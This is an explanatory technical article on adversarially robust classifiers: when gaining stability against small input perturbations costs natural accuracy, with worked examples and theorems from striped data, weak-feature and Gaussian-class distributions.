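# Accuracy and stability in adversarially robust classifiers: when robustness costs natural accuracy, and which function classes lose least

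## What accuracy and stability mean for a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly. Many classifiers with high natural accuracy are unstable, meaning that an attacker can change the predicted label by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A designer can make a classifier more stable by choosing it from a smaller set of functions or by training it on altered inputs, but the stable classifier usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. How much accuracy it loses, and whether the loss is avoidable, depends on the data, the available functions and the training.

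### An adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs that the image-recognition network AlexNet had labelled correctly until it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

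The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the network GoogLeNet and changed every input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The label went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records. To choose the direction of each change, they computed how the network's loss $J$ (its training penalty for a wrong answer) responds to each input value, and moved every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

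$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

Such tiny changes can add up in a linear model because its score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and 100,000 inputs, the score moves by 7, although no single input has changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

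### The game and its two risks

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) describes a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a classifier $f$ from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of available classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given size. The attacker then designs the best attack on that classifier, moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget.

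The budget must be stated with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose that inputs $x$ and true labels $y$ come from some data distribution. The natural risk of $f$ is its probability of error on an unaltered input, and the robust risk is the probability that the attacker can produce an error:

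$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y],$$

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \neq y].$$

The Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label at every input, has the lowest natural risk that the distribution allows. A defender who cares only about attacks would minimise robust risk instead. Adversarial training approximates this, in a formulation that Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, credit to Madry and colleagues:

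$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

In practice the training procedure searches for perturbations that raise the current model's loss, adjusts the model on the perturbed inputs, and repeats.

Finding the worst perturbation exactly usually takes too much computation for a large network, so experimenters report one of two substitutes. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under the strongest known attack within the budget. On a given test set, it is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, because a better attack might succeed where the known one failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every successful perturbation. It is a lower bound, because a proof method may fail on an input that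 no attacker could exploit.

Natural and robust risk differ by a quantity that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the boundary error: the probability that $f$ labels an input correctly but a wrong label lies within the attacker's reach. Every robust error is either an input that $f$ already gets wrong or an input that it gets right and the attacker can spoil. No input is both, so

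$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Accuracy under a worst-case attack therefore can never exceed natural accuracy. A defender can lower robust risk by fixing ordinary mistakes or by moving the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) away from the data. These two aims can conflict, and Zhang and colleagues designed the training method TRADES to balance them.

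### Margin, class stability and the Lipschitz constant

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) distinguish stability from robustness in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. A classifier is stable at an input if no allowed perturbation changes the label it assigns, and robust if that label is also correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere, but with ten equally common classes, its natural accuracy is only 10%, as is its robust accuracy at any perturbation budget.

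A constant classifier can have a lower robust risk than the Bayes classifier. Zhang and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, whose true labels alternate between stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and makes no natural errors, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust risk are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust risk is 50%.

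Stability also has a version that needs no budget. The margin of $f$ at $x$ is the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, and class stability is the average margin over the data distribution. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, who use class stability to bound how well a classifier generalises, define the two in the Euclidean norm as

$$h_f(x) = \inf\{\|x-z\|_2 : f(z) \neq f(x)\}, \qquad S(f) = \mathbb{E}[h_f(x)].$$

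For a constant classifier no such $z$ exists, and the margin is infinite by the usual convention. Class stability is an average, so it does not determine robust accuracy. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 1 at every input, and another has a margin of 0.1 at half of the inputs and 1.9 at the rest. Both have class stability 1, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change the second classifier's labels at half of the inputs and none of the first's.

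Margins are hard to compute for large networks, and designers often control the Lipschitz constant instead. Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. The Lipschitz constant of a score function $g$ is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, which *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) writes as

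$$L(g) = \sup_{x_1 \neq x_2} \frac{|g(x_1)-g(x_2)|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}.$$

Let $m(x)$ be the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest scores at input $x$. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the difference between two scores can shrink by at most $2L$ per unit of distance, so no perturbation smaller than $m(x)/(2L)$ changes the label. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind and uses it to motivate training networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

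A low Lipschitz constant is not enough to show that a classifier is robust. Dividing every score by 1,000 also divides the constant by 1,000, without changing any prediction or moving the decision boundary. Von Berg and colleagues make this objection to studies that examine only the constant. The ratio of the score gap to the constant is informative because rescaling does not change it.

### What a restriction can cost

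Suppose the defender gives up part of $\mathcal{F}$ and keeps a smaller class $\mathcal{F}'$, for instance the functions with a small Lipschitz constant. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse restrictions that make classifiers easier to interpret, but their basic inequality uses only the fact that one class lies inside the other:

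$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R_{\text{nat}}(f) \;\le\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}'} R_{\text{nat}}(f).$$

Restricting a class $\mathcal{F}$ to a subset $\mathcal{F}'$ never raises the highest natural accuracy available, because every classifier in $\mathcal{F}'$ was already in $\mathcal{F}$. The highest accuracy stays the same exactly when $\mathcal{F}'$ still contains one of the classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$ that was most accurate on natural data. A stability requirement is one such restriction. If $\mathcal{F}'$ holds the members of $\mathcal{F}$ with boundary error below some limit, the requirement doesn't lower the highest natural accuracy when one of the most accurate members of $\mathcal{F}$ already meets it.

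The same inequality holds with robust risk in place of natural risk. Restricting the function class is still useful because it excludes fragile classifiers that training would otherwise have returned, and it can make the remaining ones easier to verify.

All this concerns the best classifier in the class, but a designer with a finite training set rarely obtains it. Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of a learned classifier into approximation error, which is the risk of the best classifier the learning algorithm could return, and estimation error, which is the extra risk of the one it did return. Restricting the class cannot reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error by leaving fewer functions that fit the training data by accident. Suppose the best function in a large class misclassifies 2% of inputs and the learned one 6%, while in a smaller class the best function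 misclassifies 3% and the learned one 4%. The restriction then makes the deployed classifier more accurate.

For algorithms that minimise training error, estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between true and training error across all classifiers in the class. Shrinking the class cannot raise this bound, but it can raise or lower the estimation error itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and found that adversarial training raised its natural accuracy from 99.06% to 99.16%. A larger network reached 98.86% without adversarial training and 99.22% on average with it, though they also changed the rule for stopping training, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain. Accuracy against their own one-step attack, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Testing against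 a single simple attack overestimates robustness, but this does not affect the natural accuracies.

### Three sources of loss

The distribution, the function class and the learning process can each take accuracy away from a stable classifier. To separate their shares, fix a stability requirement, such as a boundary error of at most 5%. Write $R_{\text{all}}$ for the lowest natural risk among all classifiers whatsoever that meet it, $R_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the lowest among those in $\mathcal{F}$, and $\hat f$ for a classifier that meets it and that training actually produced. The excess risk over the Bayes classifier is then

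$$R_{\text{nat}}(\hat f) - R_{\text{Bayes}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{all}} - R_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathcal{F}} - R_{\text{all}})}_{\text{function class}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{nat}}(\hat f) - R_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{learning}}.$$

None of the terms can be negative. Experiments, though, usually compare a robust network with another trained classifier instead of the Bayes classifier, and that baseline has its own approximation and estimation errors. The robust network can therefore be more accurate than the baseline, as on MNIST.

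The distribution term is positive when inputs of different classes lie so close together that no function can match the labels and also stay stable within the budget, as in the striped example. Neither a bigger network nor more training examples can remove this loss. The defender has to accept a smaller budget or record the inputs differently, so that the classes lie further apart. If the data are separated, meaning that inputs of different classes always lie at least a fixed distance apart, the term is zero for small enough budgets.

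When the function class causes the loss, the remedy is a richer class. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and also give different outputs at different points, whereas a network with enough hidden units can represent such a function. The MNIST measurements of Szegedy and colleagues are slight evidence that richer classes do better. A linear classifier had 92.6% natural accuracy, and it took an average distortion of 0.062 to make it misclassify the whole training set. A small two-layer network had 98.46% natural accuracy and required an average distortion of 0.065. For fully flexible classes, Morris and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the optimal robust classifier approaches that of the Bayes classifier as the perturbation budget shrinks. Their bound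 is on the distance between the two boundaries, so converting it to a difference in accuracy requires knowing how much data lies between them.

The learning term combines two problems. The first is a shortage of examples, which more data can remedy. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a range of budgets over which no learning method can attain the best possible worst-case rates for natural and robust risk at the same time. The second is optimisation error, the gap left when training stops short of the best fit. Bottou and Bousquet added it to the classical pair of approximation and estimation error in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*.

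Optimising the same loss more effectively may not produce stability either. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple problems, training a network of fixed architecture yields an inaccurate or unstable classifier even though an accurate and stable network exists. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) constructs stable and unstable networks that share an architecture, minimise the same loss and can have arbitrarily close weights. If both kinds of network minimise the loss, the designer needs a different training objective to favour the stable one.

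### The gain-to-cost ratio

To compare defences, divide the points of robust accuracy gained by the points of natural accuracy lost, both measured against an unrestricted baseline $b$. With $A$ for accuracy in per cent, the gain-to-cost ratio of a classifier $f$ is

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{rob}}(f) - A_{\text{rob}}(b)}{A_{\text{nat}}(b) - A_{\text{nat}}(f)}.$$

An invented example, with every robust accuracy measured by the same attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

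| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 5% | – |
| Defence A | 90% | 50% | 45 / 5 = 9 |
| Defence B | 85% | 55% | 50 / 10 = 5 |

Defence A's ratio drops from 9 to 5 if the baseline is replaced with a stronger one that has 99% natural accuracy and the same 5% robust accuracy, even though defence A has not changed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing the natural accuracy of 186 published robust models with two baselines. One was the best ordinary model on each dataset, and the other was an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are standard image datasets.

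| Dataset, norm and budget | Natural accuracy, best ordinary model | Mean natural accuracy, robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss against best (points) | Mean loss against matched architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.50% | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 99.50% | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 96.08% | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
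| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 91.00% | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

On ImageNet, the apparent loss of natural accuracy more than doubles depending on the baseline. The matched comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the defence, but it is imperfect because Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models. Two robust models beat their matched baselines, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, so their loss is negative and the ratio has no useful meaning. Bunzel declines to combine loss and gain into one number because the trade-off has two dimensions. The objection is fair, since a ratio of 9 could describe a gain of 45 points for a loss of 5 or a gain of 0.9 for a loss of 0.1, and the accuracies should always accompany the ratio.

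The norm and budget matter just as much. At a budget of zero, robust and natural accuracy are equal, so a defence that lowers natural accuracy gains nothing. At a very large budget, no useful classifier is robust. A budget in one norm also has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows all of them to shift by that amount. This produces an $\ell_2$ change of about 1.74, which exceeds an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But that $\ell_2$ budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

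Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack aren't directly comparable in a ratio or ranking, because the first is a lower bound on a classifier's true accuracy under attack and the second is an upper bound. If a proof method certifies a classifier at 40% and the best attack leaves it at 50%, the true figure lies somewhere between, and the classifier's ratio depends on which figure is used. A defence with 45% certified accuracy may well be more robust than one with 50% accuracy under attack. Calzavara and colleagues note that fast, incomplete verification of decision-tree ensembles can report attacks on inputs that are secure, so part of the difference between two certified figures may come from the proof methods.

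An average ratio can be high even when the last step is a poor trade. Defence B has a ratio of 5 against the baseline, but moving from A to B gains 5 points of robust accuracy and loses 5 points of natural accuracy, a ratio of 1. Szegedy and colleagues recorded a similar pattern when they trained linear digit classifiers with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. Natural accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.6% and then to 80%, while the average distortion needed to defeat the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14. The two steps increased stability by nearly equal amounts, but the first reduced natural accuracy by 2 points and the second by 10.6.

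Whether a given ratio is good enough depends on how often attacks occur. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, compute the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly when an attacker alters a fraction $\rho$ of them:

$$(1-\rho)\,A_{\text{nat}} + \rho\,A_{\text{rob}}.$$

Setting this equal for the baseline and the defended classifier gives a break-even fraction of $\rho = 1/(1+G)$. Samsinger and colleagues put this fraction at about 17%, or a ratio of roughly 5, for a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its natural accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the undefended version. When a smaller share of inputs is attacked, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a defender who considers mistakes on attacked inputs worse should accept a lower ratio. In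 the invented example, defence A reduces total mistakes once attackers alter more than a tenth of the inputs, and moving from A to B reduces them further only when attackers alter more than half.

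## Data distributions on which every classifier must give up accuracy

On some data distributions, a stable classifier must make extra mistakes, however rich the function class, because inputs with different labels lie too close together or because the evidence separating the classes is so weak that the attacker can reverse it. A proof that this loss is unavoidable must cover all classifiers, including those nobody could train, so it can rely only on the data distribution and the perturbations the attacker is allowed to make.

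### Labels that alternate along a line

In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, where each stripe is as wide as the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, the constant classifier has a robust error of 50% and the Bayes classifier one of 100%. No classifier can do better than 50%. To see why, pair each input $x$ in a negative stripe with the input $x+\varepsilon$ in the positive stripe to its right (assume an even number of stripes, so that the pairs cover the whole interval). A classifier that withstands every attack at $x$ must answer "negative" everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. That range includes $x+\varepsilon$, where the true label is positive, so the classifier makes an ordinary mistake there. The same argument works in the other direction. Every input that the classifier gets robustly right therefore has a partner that it gets wrong without any attack, and

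$$A_{\text{rob}}(f) \le 1 - A_{\text{nat}}(f).$$

A classifier with 70% natural accuracy has at most 30% robust accuracy, and one with 90% has at most 10%. The inequality also gives a value for the distribution term in the excess risk. Robust accuracy is natural accuracy minus boundary error, so a classifier with a boundary error of at most 5% must have a natural error of at least 47.5%, on data that the Bayes classifier labels perfectly.

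### From one close pair to a whole distribution

A single pair of close inputs with different labels already constrains a classifier. Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, prove this for any dataset and any measure of distance between inputs. Suppose two inputs less than $\tau$ apart have targets $y$ and $y'$, and a score function $g$ comes within $u$ of the target at both. By the triangle inequality, the two scores differ by at least $|y-y'|-2u$. Dividing by the distance gives

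$$L(g) \ge \frac{|y-y'|-2u}{\tau}.$$

If two inputs 0.02 apart have targets 0 and 1, and each score must come within 0.1 of its target, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 0.8/0.02 = 40. Capping the constant at 10 limits the difference between the scores to 0.2, so at least one score misses its target by 0.4 or more. The closer the inputs are, the larger the constant must be to keep both scores within 0.1 of their targets. Under a weak continuity condition, Gottschling and colleagues extend the bound to the local Lipschitz constant at every input in a small ball around one member of the pair, so the instability extends throughout that ball.

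When two identical inputs have different targets, no function can fit both, however large its Lipschitz constant. Any prediction misses one of the targets by at least half the distance between them. Unstable classifiers have this minimum error too, so it is part of the Bayes risk and isn't caused by requiring stability.

The proposition alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost. The loss depends on how much of the distribution consists of conflicting pairs. One mislabelled photograph among a million can create a close pair, but a designer could accept an error on that photograph and keep the classifier smooth everywhere else.

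Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, supplies a way to count them. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal applied it to this problem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). For two equally common classes, the argument runs as follows. Match the positive inputs with the negative ones in any way that uses up both classes. If a matched pair $x, x'$ lies at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them is within the attacker's reach from both. The classifier gives that point only one label, so the attacker can cause an error at $x$ or at $x'$. At least half of the inputs in such pairs are therefore robust errors, and the best matching $\pi$ gives the strongest bound:

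$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) \ge \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \min_{\pi} \Pr_{\pi}\big[\|x-x'\| > 2\varepsilon\big]\Big).$$

The probability on the right-hand side is a transport cost, to which a pair contributes 1 if its members are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and 0 otherwise. When $\varepsilon = 0$, only identical inputs conflict, and the right-hand side is the Bayes risk. Pydi and Jog also approached adversarial training through optimal transport, and Morris and colleagues credit them with proving that some classifier attains the lowest robust risk.

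Robust error can have a high lower bound even when stability requires no loss of natural accuracy. When the stripes have a fixed width $w$ and the attacker has a smaller budget $r$, the share of inputs within $r$ of a stripe's edge is $2r/w$, ignoring the two ends of the interval. This share is the robust error of the Bayes classifier. For budgets up to $w/4$, the transport bound is also $2r/w$, because shifting the inputs near each edge by $2r$ matches them with inputs of the other class. No classifier can then have lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, so giving up natural accuracy gains nothing, even though robust error may be as high as 50%. Once the budget exceeds $w/4$, the constant classifier is more robust than the Bayes classifier, and robustness conflicts with natural accuracy.

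### Many weak features and one strong feature

In the striped example, the attacker moves inputs across a visible boundary between the classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a distribution in which the attacker instead reverses a large number of faint clues. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d+1$ features:

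$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p,\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p,\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim N(\eta y, 1).$$

The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label $y$ with probability $p \ge 1/2$. Each weak feature is a normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

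An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This change is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the average to $-0.03y$, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same budget is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of the features escapes the problem. Any classifier with natural accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

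$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. Their proof needs only two error rates. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and $\beta$ its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is misleading, both averaged over the two labels.

1. The strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, so the natural error is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. By assumption this is at most $\delta$.
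2. The attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature and leaves the strong feature alone. The weak features now have exactly the distribution that belongs to the label $-y$.
3. If the strong feature matched $y$, the altered input has the same distribution as an ordinary input with label $-y$ and a misleading strong feature. The classifier answers $-y$ on such inputs except with probability $\beta$, so it gives the true label $y$ with probability $\beta$.
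4. If the strong feature was misleading, every feature now points to $-y$, and the classifier gives the true label with probability $\alpha$.
5. Accuracy under this attack is therefore $p\beta + (1-p)\alpha$. Because $p \ge 1/2$, this is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\alpha + (1-p)\beta\big)$, which is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. The worst attack within the budget can only do more damage.

With $p = 0.95$, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% natural accuracy, the maximum robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it for any perturbation budget below 1.

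The loss of natural accuracy is unavoidable on this distribution, but the gain in robust accuracy is much larger. Replacing a classifier that has 99% natural accuracy with the one that reads only the strong feature loses 4 points of natural accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy, or at least 19 points gained for each point lost. If the strong feature were right only 75% of the time, that minimum would fall to 3. The trade-off here depends on how well the features that the attacker cannot reverse predict the label.

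### Which classifiers the theorem covers

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to any classifier, including deep networks, because its proof uses only error rates. Morris and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as an incompatibility over linear classifiers. They may have had in mind Nakkiran's later result, which concerns simple function classes, or a separate theorem in the Tsipras paper that does concern linear classifiers. That theorem covers the support-vector machine, a standard method for fitting a linear boundary with a wide margin, when $p \le 0.975$ and $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$. Under these conditions, ordinary training produces more than 99% natural accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$, while adversarial training produces a classifier whose natural and robust accuracy are both $p$.

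The theorem holds even for a classifier chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, so neither a richer function class nor more training examples can remove the loss of accuracy.

A designer can still try to restrict the attacker. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, suppose that the attacker cannot touch $k$ of the weak features. The sign of their average is then a second strong feature, and it is right with probability

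$$p' = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{k}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. They replace $p$ with $p'$ in the bound and note that $p'$ exceeds 99% once $k$ reaches $9/\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.03$ and 10,000 weak features, that would mean protecting all of them. Protecting half gives a classifier with 98.3% natural and robust accuracy, compared with 95% from the original strong feature. Strictly, the bound with $p'$ is not a ceiling, because a classifier could combine the protected features with $x_1$ and do slightly better than either. The correction only strengthens their point.

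The theorem still holds for the original attacker, and their reply is useful in practice only if a system has inputs that an attacker cannot alter. For road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues took the sign's shape from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign but did not change the octagon in the lidar data.

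Ordinary images may not resemble the constructed distribution. An $\ell_\infty$ attack shifts a linear score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a linear classifier under attack gains from a feature only if the feature's correlation with the label, $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$, exceeds $\varepsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues looked for this threshold in a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training put weight only on the strongly correlated pixels. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the most correlated pixels and gradually added weaker ones, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

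This is good evidence that linear classifiers use weak features in real images. It does not establish that every digit classifier must, and measured distances between classes in image datasets suggest that some need not. People's ability to recognise altered images is another common reason to believe that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are far from perfect on vision benchmarks, and that networks may surpass them on some tasks because they use brittle features that people ignore.

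### Two overlapping Gaussian classes

The trade-off also appears in a far more ordinary setting, where a single measurement separates two classes imperfectly. Suppose that positive inputs follow a normal distribution with mean $+1$, negative inputs follow one with mean $-1$, both have variance 1, and 80% of inputs are positive. The Bayes classifier answers "positive" wherever the positive class, weighted by its frequency, has the higher density. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, give the general formula for the point where two weighted Gaussian densities cross. In this case it is

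$$t_0 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx -0.69.$$

Now let the attacker move each input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Against a threshold, the best attack lowers every positive input by 0.5 and raises every negative one by 0.5. The effect is the same as moving the class means to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the best threshold for those means is

$$t_\varepsilon = -\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx -1.39.$$

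No classifier has a lower robust error than the threshold at $-1.39$. The attacker can apply the same shifts against any classifier, which turns the task into ordinary classification with means $\pm 0.5$, and this threshold is the Bayes classifier for that task.

| Classifier | Natural error | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at −0.69 (Bayes) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Threshold at −1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
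| Always "positive" | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Moving the threshold lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points. It reduces total mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 53% of the inputs. The loss in natural accuracy falls on the rarer, negative class, whose error rate rises from 37.9% to 65.0%, while the error rate on positive inputs falls from 4.5% to 0.9%. Under attack, the Bayes classifier is slightly less accurate than a rule that ignores the input.

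When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays at 0 for every budget below 1. Natural error is 15.9% and robust error at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 30.9%. The same classifier minimizes both, so giving up natural accuracy would not reduce robust error. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues study Gaussian classes in higher dimensions in *Provable Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) and also find that the trade-off grows as the classes become less balanced.

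Small budgets reduce natural accuracy very little in this example. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the threshold moves only to $-0.77$, and natural error rises by less than 0.05 points because error changes slowly near its minimum. Morris and colleagues prove more generally that when the Bayes boundary is smooth and the class densities cross cleanly there, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of it. When the Bayes boundary has corners, the distance can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

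Al Makdah and colleagues reach a related conclusion without a perturbation budget. They define a classifier's sensitivity as the largest rate at which its accuracy changes when an attacker shifts a parameter of the data distribution, such as a class mean. Moving the boundary slightly from its most accurate position does not change accuracy to first order, but it usually does change sensitivity, so a small move can lower sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Their proof assumes that one parameter has a strictly larger effect than all the others. The two equal classes above violate this assumption because shifting either mean has the same effect, so the theorem does not contradict a threshold that stays at 0. Their sensitivity describes small changes to a whole distribution, so it does not translate directly into accuracy against an attacker who alters each input separately.

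### A loss that remains with unlimited data

Balanced classes do not always remove the conflict when there is more than one feature. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, states the best robust classifier for two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and credits earlier work with closely related forms. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ smaller than the length of $\mu$. The classifier is linear, with weights

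$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \ge 0 \text{ solves } \tau\|w\|_2 = \varepsilon.$$

With no attacker, $\tau$ is zero and the weights are the Bayes weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the features are independent, each Bayes weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, so a feature with a small mean can still have a large weight if it varies little. A larger attack budget increases $\tau$, which shifts weight towards the features with large means.

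The fixed-shift argument from the one-dimensional case explains the formula. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ against the direction of $w$, towards the wrong class, the class mean becomes $\mu - \tau w$, which equals $\Sigma w$ by the definition of $w$. The Bayes weights for the shifted classes are then $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma w = w$, so no classifier does better than $w$ against this attack. No other attack within the budget lowers the accuracy of $w$ more.

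In one example, two independent features have means 1 and 0.5 and variances 1 and 0.25. The Bayes classifier weights them 1 to 2. At an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.47, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the best robust classifier weights them equally. This raises natural error from 7.9% to 9.0% and lowers robust error from 25.2% to 22.8%. The classes are balanced, and the whole loss comes from the unequal variances. If the variances were equal, the two classifiers would have the same weights up to scale, and robustness would not reduce natural accuracy.

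Kumano uses this formula to study linear transformers, a simplified form of the network design behind large language models. The network performs in-context learning, meaning that it receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and classifies a further input without changing its parameters. Each task applies a different random rotation to the same two Gaussian classes. The attacker perturbs only the input to be classified, not the examples.

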